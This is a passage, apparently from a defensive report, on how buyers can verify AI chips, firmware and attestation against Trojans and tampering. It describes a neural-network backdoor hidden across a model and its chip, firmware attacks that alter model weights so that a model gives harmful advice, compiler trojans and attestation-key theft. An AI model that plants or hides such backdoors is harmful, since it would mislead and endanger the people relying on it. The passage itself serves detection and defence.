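However, both programs also missed the ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so they would have failed even without the split. Two other methods, which examine how the model processes each image, give better evidence that the split matters. They caught 81% to 100% of the marked images when the model had the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than chance with HAMLOCK.

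A buyer therefore has to test the model and the chip together, although even that may not be enough. Two more detection programs, tested on the combined system using only its inputs and outputs, also did no better than chance. A buyer who doesn't know the mark can't realistically search for it, since a square of nine colour pixels has 2<sup>216</sup> possible versions.

The car manufacturer would do better to keep its original model, run it on another company's processor, and compare the two systems' results for a share of the real images. The results should differ whenever an image shows a marked door with a scratch. They will also differ occasionally for harmless reasons, such as rounding, so someone would have to look at the images. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, recommends inspecting the finished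 silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use.

The experiment gives less evidence about whether hardware tests would find the Trojan, because the researchers produced the circuits in design software and never had a chip made to test. They calculate that the circuits would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power use, and argue that this is too little to detect. They also left out GPUs, because they were studying custom chips for small devices.

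### Comparing chips with their layouts

Another way to find a Trojan is to look at the chip itself. In 2023, Endres Puschner and co-authors described a contest in which a "red team" made hidden changes and a "blue team" tried to find them. The four chips they used, which one of the researchers had designed for earlier work, came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations of manufacturing. A smaller number means newer technology and smaller circuits.

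The red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered their layouts, the drawings a factory makes chips from. The blue team then exposed the lowest layers of each chip with chemicals and polishing, and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Its software compared the pictures with the altered layouts one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that performs a single operation, such as reversing a bit.

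According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms to check.

In 24 of the 40 changes, the red team replaced one standard cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues report the results for these replacements, along with those of a method they later developed and tried on the same pictures.

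| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the later method | False alarms with the later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The later method compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections between a chip's layers, which show up as bright dots in the images. It did badly on the 65 nm chip because the software misidentified other bright spots as vias. Each chip had only six replacements, so none of these results gives a precise estimate of recall.

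The red team also made the search easier by choosing replacement cells at random. A better-informed saboteur would choose replacements that look like the original cells. When Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells of equal width, they found five pairs in the 28 nm chip that had different functions but identical patterns of vias. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had none. In most of the pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

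To show what a saboteur could do with such a pair, they then swapped two cells in the design of a small processor, so that every program appeared to have permission to do anything. They didn't have the processor made, but their pictures of the two kinds of cell show no usable difference.

This Trojan has no trigger, so a functional test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. A trigger would hide it from such a test but would require altering many more cells, leaving more changes to find under the microscope. A buyer who uses both functional tests and microscopy is therefore harder to fool than one who uses either alone.

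The chip's designer can remove the problem by not using cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types of cell from the 28 nm processor, its area, delay and power use each rose by less than 0.05%. A buyer can't make this change but can ask whether the vendor has.

### Where the trusted layout comes from

Comparing a chip with its layout shows only whether the two match. In the 2023 contest, the faults were in the layouts rather than the chips, but the software would have raised the same alarms if a factory had altered the chips instead.

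The layout comes from the designer, so the method tests the foundry and not the design. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is free of Trojans when it leaves the design company. If an employee at a GPU company had hidden a Trojan in the layout, the foundry would reproduce it and every cell would match. For that company's customers, the layout is a vendor instrument, and a match could mean that the layout and the chip contain the same error.

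Checking the design requires reviewing the source code that describes it. The NVDLA block that Hasan and colleagues simulated accepted requests without proof of permission, and the request format has no field for such proof. A chip with this weakness would still match its layout, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

Even after carefully reviewing the source code, the buyer needs to know that the chip's layout came from that code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned layout against its source code among the problems that still need research.

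Some tests use a reference chip, one known to be good, instead of a layout. For example, the tester measures the reference chip's power use and looks for differences in other chips. Becker and colleagues ask where such a chip would come from. If the factory put the same Trojan in every chip, they will all match. A laboratory could measure a few chips, take them apart under a microscope to confirm that they are sound, and keep the measurements as the reference. But it would still need a trusted layout to confirm this. A small Trojan may also change the power use by less than the normal variation between chips.

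### Trojans without any change in shape

Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that leaves the shapes of all the wires and transistors unchanged. To make a transistor, a factory adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to selected areas of the silicon. There are two types of dopant, and using the wrong type in certain places can leave a circuit's output stuck at 1. The researchers expected this change to be extremely difficult to see.

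They applied the idea to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use this generator to make secret keys. Part of it encrypts the contents of one 128-bit store, using a second store as the key. Both stores normally hold random bits. The Trojan fixes the whole key and 96 bits of the other store. The output then depends on only 32 random bits, so an attacker who knows the fixed bits has about four billion possibilities to try, which is easy for a computer.

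The altered generator still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness. It also passed its built-in self-test, which feeds in a fixed input and reduces the 512-bit result to a short checksum. Many results share the same checksum, and the Trojan's wrong result had the same checksum as the correct result. The Trojan was always active, so there was no trigger to find.

In another design, an encryption circuit, the researchers changed only the power use of two gates. For some inputs, an altered gate used almost twice as much energy as before, which let someone measuring the chip's power work out the secret key. The circuit still gave the right answer for every input, so it would have passed even an exhaustive functional test.

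A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that the dopants are visible after all. They made a test chip that used the same principle, then removed its upper layers, down to the contacts that touch the transistors. Under an electron microscope, all the relevant combinations of dopants looked different. However, photographing this layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as photographing a layer of metal wiring. Dorschel and colleagues still expect that getting good pictures of the dopants across a whole chip will be expensive and difficult.

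### Infrared and X-ray inspection

An electron microscope can show details a few nanometres wide, but exposing them destroys the chip. Infrared light can pass through the back of a chip without damaging it, because silicon is transparent at wavelengths above about 1,000 nm. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) used a modified digital camera to photograph chips this way while they were still on their circuit boards.

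These pictures show details about 1,000 nm wide, which is enough to count blocks of memory and see their sizes. A logic gate in a 28 nm chip is only about 800 nm tall, too small to show clearly. Huang therefore proposes combining infrared pictures with a self-test inside the chip. The self-test would check the small circuits, and the pictures would rule out the large extra circuit that a Trojan would need to fake the self-test's answers. This works only if the designer makes the self-test hard enough to fake.

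Infrared imaging is better at finding hidden memory. A program can't realistically search every possible address for hidden memory, but even the smallest memory blocks are large enough to show up in an infrared picture, according to Huang's blog, bunniestudios. The buyer has to know how many blocks there should be, so imaging works best on chips with a published design.

Infrared inspection also requires a chip with bare silicon on its back. Huang wrote in slides for 38C3, a 2024 hackers' congress, that the method doesn't work on chips in plastic packages, and that some manufacturers use silicon that scatters too much light.

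X-rays can give a three-dimensional picture. The best resolution so far is 4 nm, which Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) achieved with a commercial chip of the 7 nm generation in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*. Individual transistors were visible, but the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the researchers cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip, so this test destroyed the chip too.

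Speed is also a problem. The researchers recorded 14,000 points a second. If each point is a cube 4 nm wide, scanning one square millimetre of a chip to a depth of 5 micrometres would take about 175 years.

Coarser images take much less time to make. The number of X-ray photons needed rises with the fourth power of the sharpness, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, so an image ten times coarser needs a ten-thousandth as many. At the same synchrotron, researchers reached a resolution of 18.9 nm on a chip of the 16 nm generation, using a related method that doesn't require cutting out a piece.

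Ordinary laboratories have much less powerful equipment. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial X-ray scanners at 300 to 1,000 nm and says the industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm. A buyer without access to a synchrotron can therefore check a chip's large structures without damaging it, but not its individual gates.

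### What the experiments leave open

Researchers planted all of these faults themselves, so the detection rates apply to the changes they chose to test. The pairs of matching cells show that the random cell swaps of 2023 were easier to find than those a careful saboteur would make. The newest chip in that contest was a 28 nm chip, several generations older than the one in the 4 nm X-ray picture. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as circuits shrink, but they had only one 28 nm chip to judge from.

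Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. By the sampling formulas given earlier, a sample may be enough to catch a change to the masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, because such a change affects every chip. It is probably not enough to catch a few chips swapped during shipping.

The work required limits the sample further. Once the 28 nm chip had been photographed, Dorschel and colleagues needed about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of human checking to analyse it. Preparing and photographing the chip also requires special equipment and skilled staff. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), most organisations rely on quick functional checks for such reasons.

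None of these works describes a confirmed hardware Trojan in a commercial AI chip. In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a real Trojan in any chip and that all the examples came from academic research. In 2025, Amgain and colleagues cited documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips and secure boot modules, but acknowledged that incidents in AI accelerators had not been widely observed. China has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in its H20 accelerator, but this is not evidence that one exists.

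The lack of confirmed cases is only partly reassuring, because few buyers have looked inside their chips and the best-hidden Trojans would pass most of the tests described here. But the car manufacturer has no particular reason to suspect its 320 GPUs, and it would learn little from taking a few apart without a trusted layout to compare them with. It would gain more from keeping records of who handled the hardware between the factory and delivery, and from repeating a random share of its important work on another company's chips.

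## Matching the firmware in a device to the code that was reviewed

Firmware, like a chip's layout, may not have come from the code that somebody reviewed. A vendor may let an expert read its source code, but the buyer's device runs machine instructions that the vendor made from some version of that code. Checking firmware is cheaper than checking chips because nobody has to destroy the device.

### From source code to a running device

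Firmware goes through five stages:

1. Programmers write source code, which people can read.
2. A compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that the processor follows.
3. The vendor packs the binary into an update and adds a digital signature.
4. The device checks the signature and stores the update in its permanent memory. This stored copy is the installed image.
5. When the device starts, it loads the image into working memory and runs it.

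A code review covers the source code but not the later steps that turn it into a signed firmware file. The signature proves that someone with the vendor's key signed that exact file, but it doesn't prove which source code the file came from. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had planted a program on a build machine at SolarWinds, an American software company. The program swapped in a malicious source file while the compiler was running. The company's source code archive stayed clean, and SolarWinds signed the altered update and sent it to thousands of customers.

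### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The best-documented attempt to match a vendor's binaries to its source code began in November 2010, when Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. The centre, set up under an agreement with the British government, examined Huawei products that British telecoms operators used.

Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but the government controlled much of the rest. The staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products they examined. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, which reported every year to the National Security Adviser. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual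 Report 2021* (2021), the government also paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

The auditors, Ernst & Young, found no major concerns, but the arrangement had weaknesses. In 2019, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators. In 2020, Huawei delivered six of nine requested hardware items late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice.

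### Why the centre could not match the binaries

The centre's staff wanted to establish binary equivalence, which means building a product from its source code and getting a binary that matches the vendor's official release, with any differences explained.

Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had sent them only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. By the board's 2018 report, the centre had a repeatable build of one broadband product. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on versions of other software that didn't fit their networks.

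The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) traces the problem to the way Huawei built its software:

- The build machines often contained leftovers from earlier builds.
- Many tools were long out of support, and some compilers could produce different output from the same source code.
- Components with the same version number sometimes contained significantly different code.

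Eight years after the centre opened, the NCSC therefore could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks.

Later progress was slow. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre had verified eight product builds, but calls this a "bespoke project" because Huawei's normal build process still didn't routinely produce matching binaries. In 2020, Huawei again met the standard for eight builds and committed to meeting it from that December for every official release of its network products sold in Britain.

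Four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so the centre couldn't rely on anyone else's analysis. A buyer of AI servers can avoid some of this extra work by asking for the same firmware release that the vendor's other customers run.

Binary equivalence doesn't improve the code itself. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019, partly because its staff had become better at finding them. Many were basic, such as default passwords. While fixing one set of critical flaws, Huawei added a command that switched off other layers of protection. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre had reported, but the board saw no overall improvement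 in software quality that year.

The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. This judgment covers only the defects the centre found. Poor engineering also makes sabotage harder to recognise, because a deliberate flaw would look like another mistake.

### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build produces an identical binary whenever anyone compiles the same source code in the same specified way. Most builds don't do this by default. The compiler may store the time or the name of a folder in the binary, or process files in whatever order the machine lists them. Two builds of the same code made five minutes apart can therefore differ even if nobody tampered with either one.

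Making and using a reproducible build takes six steps:

1. The vendor records the exact version of the source code, the compiler, the libraries and every setting.
2. It removes the causes of variation, for example by storing a fixed date and sorting the files by name.
3. A reviewer sets up a clean machine from this record and builds the firmware.
4. The reviewer calculates the binary's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
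5. Other people build the firmware on their own machines and compare hashes.
6. The buyer compares the agreed result with the vendor's release, and then with the image in the device.

Rebuilding SolarWinds' software from its archive on a clean machine would have exposed the attack, because the result would have lacked the malicious code.

The buyer can check whether their own build matches the official update by attaching the update's signature to it. The signature will be valid only if the two files are the same. The buyer has to copy the signature because creating it requires the vendor's secret key.

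Altered firmware can return a copy of the original when a program tries to read it, so the safest way to check a device is to read its memory chip directly with separate equipment. Some vendors also encrypt the image, so the buyer needs their help to compare it with the reviewed code. Many devices can instead send a signed report of the firmware they are running, but the buyer then has to trust the vendor's keys.

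### Ken Thompson's compiler

If everyone who repeats a build uses the same sabotaged compiler, they will all get the same sabotaged binary, and their hashes will match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It works like this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
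2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this altered code once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker then deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But compiling the clean compiler code with the sabotaged binary produces another sabotaged compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could work in lower-level software and in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

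### David A. Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a way to detect this attack in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result is a new compiler, B.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. The result is C.
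3. Compare C with the binary that A produces when it compiles its own source code.

B's instructions differ from A's because T translates code in its own way. But B and an untampered A come from the same source code, so they should follow the same rules and produce identical output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, the two outputs will differ.

The method assumes that the tester has A's complete source code, that the compiler gives the same output every time, and that the computer running the test doesn't alter the results. T may have faults, even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. A compiler from an unrelated company is a sensible choice for T.

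A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source code contains a backdoor, the binaries will still match, and a reviewer has to find the backdoor by reading the code. Buyers of AI hardware have a more basic problem, because they often have the source code for neither the firmware nor the compiler that built it.

### Small computers inside an AI server

An AI server contains several small computers with their own firmware. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff restart, monitor and update the server remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network traffic and other data centre tasks. Each GPU also runs firmware. Vendors keep much of this code closed.

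These components can have serious flaws without any sabotage. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working attacks.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker could use such a component to change an AI model. Its researchers remotely altered a model's weights, greatly increasing the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware generated advice to stay at home for a user with chest pain. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

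The attack generally requires network access to a DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. An attacker who gets in through the DPU can then read and change the server's memory. Attackers can also get in through the host computer, which *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) calls the easiest target because it depends on an operating system, graphics drivers and other software.

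Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform but said the method could apply to other manufacturers' platforms. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. NVIDIA told CNN that it had found nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside experts considered the findings credible, and one called the attacks fundamentally the same as earlier attacks that access memory directly. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from the publicity. The demonstration is good evidence that a badly configured server is vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many servers are vulnerable.

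Matching firmware to its source code might not reveal an attack that changes only the model in working memory, because the stored model and the firmware keep their correct hashes. The car manufacturer should therefore confirm that the memory protections are on.

### Reviews by outside experts

Few buyers could persuade a vendor to open a centre like the one in Banbury. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data centres, started a cheaper alternative in 2023. Its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme is meant to let many customers rely on one review of a device's firmware.

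Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list and negotiates with it what the review will cover. The framework doesn't specify who pays, but presumably the vendor does, because the contract is between the vendor and the reviewer. A reviewer must not be controlled by a company it audits, and it can lose its approval for poor work.

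The review can be done at three levels. The first looks for flaws in the source code and design, such as built-in passwords or ways around the signature check. The second also covers the boundaries between components, and the third also covers resistance to physical attacks. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a third-level review in which they tried to make a chip skip its firmware checks by disturbing it electrically or by similar means, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

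The vendor receives a detailed report, which usually stays confidential. The public gets a description of the scope and a short signed report that lists vulnerabilities with severity scores and identifies the firmware by its hash. The vendor may hold back findings that need time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. A review has no pass or fail. Kondziela and colleagues explain that the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. The public reports may give too favourable a picture, because vendors can keep embarrassing results private.

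A buyer can still compare the hash in the report with the hash of the firmware in the device. If they differ, the review covered another version. If they match, the buyer should ask whether the reviewer built that binary from the source code. If the reviewer only copied the hash from the vendor, the match doesn't show that the firmware came from the reviewed code, which was the problem that concerned the centre in Banbury.

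### Caliptra and open designs

Some designs, such as Caliptra, are open source. Caliptra is a root of trust, a small block inside a larger chip that provides the starting point for checking the other firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded it, according to IOActive (2026), a security firm that carries out S.A.F.E. reviews. NCC Group, another approved reviewer, audited Caliptra's firmware under S.A.F.E., and the short report is public.

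Any buyer can read Caliptra's code, or pay someone to read it, without the vendor's permission. But a chip maker has to build the Caliptra block into its product, and the block's first instructions are fixed in the silicon. To confirm that a particular chip contains the published design, the buyer would need the kind of microscope inspection described earlier. Caliptra is also only one part of the chip, and the firmware it helps to check may be closed source.

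### What an audit can establish

An audit can find known kinds of flaw, and a reproducible build can show that a binary came from the code the auditors read, but neither can rule out hidden behaviour. A saboteur can write a backdoor that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a message, and a reviewer may overlook it among millions of lines. If a reviewer finds it, the vendor can call it a bug, and the code alone may not show that it was deliberate. Firmware may also fetch new instructions after the audit.

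The NCSC's *Vendor Security Assessment* warns that any such assessment "will always be fallible" because it is based only on examples of a vendor's behaviour. It advises operators to spot-check actual products rather than rely on the vendor's documents alone.

The car manufacturer can make one such check without source code. Its forty servers are the same model, so after the same update their firmware images should be identical, apart from serial numbers and settings. The engineers can read the images from a few randomly chosen servers and compare their hashes with each other and with the hash of the vendor's official release. A server whose firmware differs may have missed an update, or someone may have altered it on the way to the factory. The comparison would not find a backdoor in the official release.

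## Attestation and location checks when the vendor holds the keys

Reading firmware directly from a memory chip takes too long to repeat on every device. Attestation is quicker. The device sends a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running, so the buyer doesn't need to open the server. However, the vendor created the key that signs the statement and usually supplies the values used to check it.

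### How GPU attestation works

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how NVIDIA uses such keys on its H100 GPU. The process has seven steps:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the chip.
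2. NVIDIA signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
3. When the GPU starts, it calculates hashes of its firmware and settings, called measurements. It combines some of them with its built-in secret to produce another private key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. The buyer's computer sends the GPU a new random number, called a challenge.
5. The GPU returns a signed report containing the challenge and 64 measurement records.
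6. A program called the verifier checks the signature and the chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
7. The verifier downloads the reference values, which are the published fingerprints of approved firmware, from another NVIDIA service. The GPU passes if its measurements match them.

The challenge stops anyone from reusing an old report. Without it, an operator could record a report in January, change the firmware, and send the same report in June.

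NVIDIA offers a cloud service that does the checking and returns a signed verdict. It also publishes an open-source toolkit that lets buyers run a verifier themselves. The table shows who controls each part of the process in both cases.

| Part of the process | With NVIDIA's cloud verifier | With the buyer's verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Certificates and revocation | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
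| Random challenge | Buyer | Buyer |
| Measuring and signing | NVIDIA's chip and firmware | NVIDIA's chip and firmware |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Comparison and verdict | NVIDIA | Buyer |

Running the verifier gives the buyer control of only the last row, but it lets the buyer inspect the report, keep it, and insist on one firmware version even if NVIDIA approves several. The car manufacturer could also save the measurements from all 320 GPUs on the day they arrive. If a GPU's measurements later change and nobody has installed an update or altered a setting, the engineers should investigate, even if the new measurements still match NVIDIA's reference values.

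Using a second company's verifier may add less independence than it seems to. Intel runs its own attestation service, but in the arrangement Intel describes for NVIDIA GPUs, NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU's report against NVIDIA's reference values. Intel's service independently checks only the Intel part of the machine.

### What a successful attestation proves

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The words "authentic" and "unmodified" are mostly justified. If the keys are still secret, a pass proves that a genuine NVIDIA key recently signed measurements that NVIDIA approves. This is good evidence that the GPU isn't counterfeit and that nobody altered its firmware during shipping.

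A GPU can pass attestation without "operating as intended". One slow wire can make it multiply wrongly even when it is running the right firmware, so the defective GPUs in ByteDance's data centres could have passed attestation.

A pass also doesn't show that the approved firmware is sound or that it matches reviewed source code. If intruders slipped malicious code into NVIDIA's build process, as they did at SolarWinds, NVIDIA would unknowingly publish the malicious firmware's hash as a reference value. Every infected GPU would then pass, and a GPU still running the clean version might fail. A hardware Trojan in the chip's circuits would not change the firmware's hash.

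### Flaws in a GPU that passes

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it, even from the computer's operators. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, examined confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100. They had to reconstruct much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments, because NVIDIA leaves many details undocumented.

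In one experiment, researchers tried to read all of the GPU's control registers, which hold settings and status, from the untrusted host computer. With the protection on, 99.78% of about four million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. The researchers couldn't tell whether these registers were dangerous because NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of them do, so they asked the company to explain them.

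The researchers also studied six routes by which data travels between the central processor and the GPU. On the route for control commands, the system encrypted the commands but left information about their order and status exposed. Someone controlling the host could watch this information and might be able to make the system repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers could not properly assess the route that carries the customer's programs and data because the software that manages it is closed source.

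Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. The weaknesses they found are much less serious than a stolen key, and the researchers didn't demonstrate stealing a customer's model. But a GPU with these weaknesses still passes attestation, because they are part of the design that NVIDIA approved.

### Attacks on the keys

Attestation depends on the signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain such keys from recent Intel processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the memory and the main board to record encrypted data. The equipment costs less than $1,000. On recent AMD processors, the attack recovered keys used by software inside a protected virtual machine (an isolated part of the server), but not the keys that sign attestation reports.

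The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt memory predictably. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes, so an observer can learn from repetitions. Fixing this requires changing the processor's hardware.

TEE.fail took keys from central processors, not GPUs, but SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that the attack "also breaks GPU attestation". NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on a protected virtual machine on the central processor. With an attestation key stolen from an Intel processor, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected.

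AMD and Intel both published advisories. Intel (2025) said the work did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, points out that the chip makers still promise to protect data even when an attacker has taken over the whole operating system. The two positions are compatible because an attacker can take over an operating system without physical access to the memory, but a customer could easily miss the difference.

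How much this matters depends on who has the server. A guarded data centre makes the attack harder, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that both the chip maker and the organisation operating a machine should vouch for it. That helps a customer who trusts the operator, but not a government that suspects the operator of smuggling the chips.

Another attack needs no physical access. AMD's processors derive their signing keys from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so that old firmware can't sign as if it were new. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how attackers who can run their own code on outdated firmware in AMD's Milan generation of server processors can extract that secret. A machine running old, vulnerable firmware could then give the buyer renting it a report with a valid signature and the up-to-date version number.

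### Platform certificates

GPU attestation covers only one part of a server, so someone could still replace a network card or memory module on the way to the buyer. A platform certificate, which is a signed list of the parts that were in the machine when it left the factory, helps detect this.

NIST's guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), demonstrates the method with commercial laptops and servers:

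1. The manufacturer records the parts, usually with their model and serial numbers.
2. It signs the list and links it to the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own private key.
3. When the machine arrives, the buyer runs a program that checks the signature and makes the TPM prove that it holds the right key.
4. The program reads which parts are now in the machine and compares them with the list.

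If a server left the factory with a drive numbered 1001 and arrives with one numbered 2002, the comparison fails. An authorised repair causes the same failure until someone issues an updated certificate.

In NIST's demonstration, much of the checking software came from the companies that made the machines. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied tools for their own servers, and Intel supplied one for its machines. For some laptops, the project used an open-source program from the US National Security Agency. A vendor's tool is adequate for catching someone who swaps parts after the machine leaves the factory, because the vendor has no reason to hide the swap. Its results are much weaker evidence against a vendor that installed the wrong part itself, because the vendor also wrote the list of parts the tool checks against.

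Serial numbers are also easier to copy than private keys. A replacement part can pass a serial number check if someone programs it to report the original's number. The car manufacturer can get better protection for its GPUs by asking for a list of their identity certificates before they ship and having each GPU sign a challenge on arrival. A substitute GPU could present a copy of the certificate but could not sign with the original's key.

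### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

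NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips have no kill switches either, and argued that building them in would give hackers an opportunity.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its accusation. It could have supported it with firmware, a recording of unexplained network traffic, or a command that shut down a chip while independent engineers watched. A proposal by American lawmakers is not evidence about a chip that NVIDIA had already designed. But outsiders can't confirm NVIDIA's denial either, because much of the firmware is closed.

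Attestation can't settle the dispute, because it can show a Chinese buyer only that an H20 runs firmware approved by NVIDIA, and the accusation is that NVIDIA itself put something harmful in the product. Functional tests can't rule out a hidden trigger either. This leaves the accusation unsupported and the denial unverified. Either way, a buyer worried about remote commands can reduce the risk by keeping the GPUs on a network with no outside connections.

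### Measuring distance by signal delay

American lawmakers wanted a way to catch smugglers who move restricted chips to China. One method combines attestation with a timing check. A server at a known location sends a challenge to a chip, which signs it and sends it back. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated the technology on NVIDIA's H100.

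No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is:

d = 300 × t / 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling there and back, so a round-trip delay of 1 ms places the chip within 150 km of the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the true limit is usually nearer 100 km, but a cautious tester uses 150 km because part of the route might be a radio link.

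Suppose a company says its GPUs are in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives a signed reply after 10 ms. The chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out mainland China. If the reply takes 40 ms, the limit is 6,000 km and the test can't distinguish Malaysia from China. The chip may still be in Malaysia, because busy networks, indirect routes and signing the reply all add delay. If signing takes 5 ms, it adds 750 km to the limit unless the tester can safely subtract it.

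A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Forwarding the challenge to a distant chip only adds to the delay. With a stolen key, however, an accomplice near the server could sign the replies while the chip is thousands of kilometres away. This makes physical attacks matter more for location checks than for most uses of attestation, since the person under suspicion has the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

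### Fleet Intelligence

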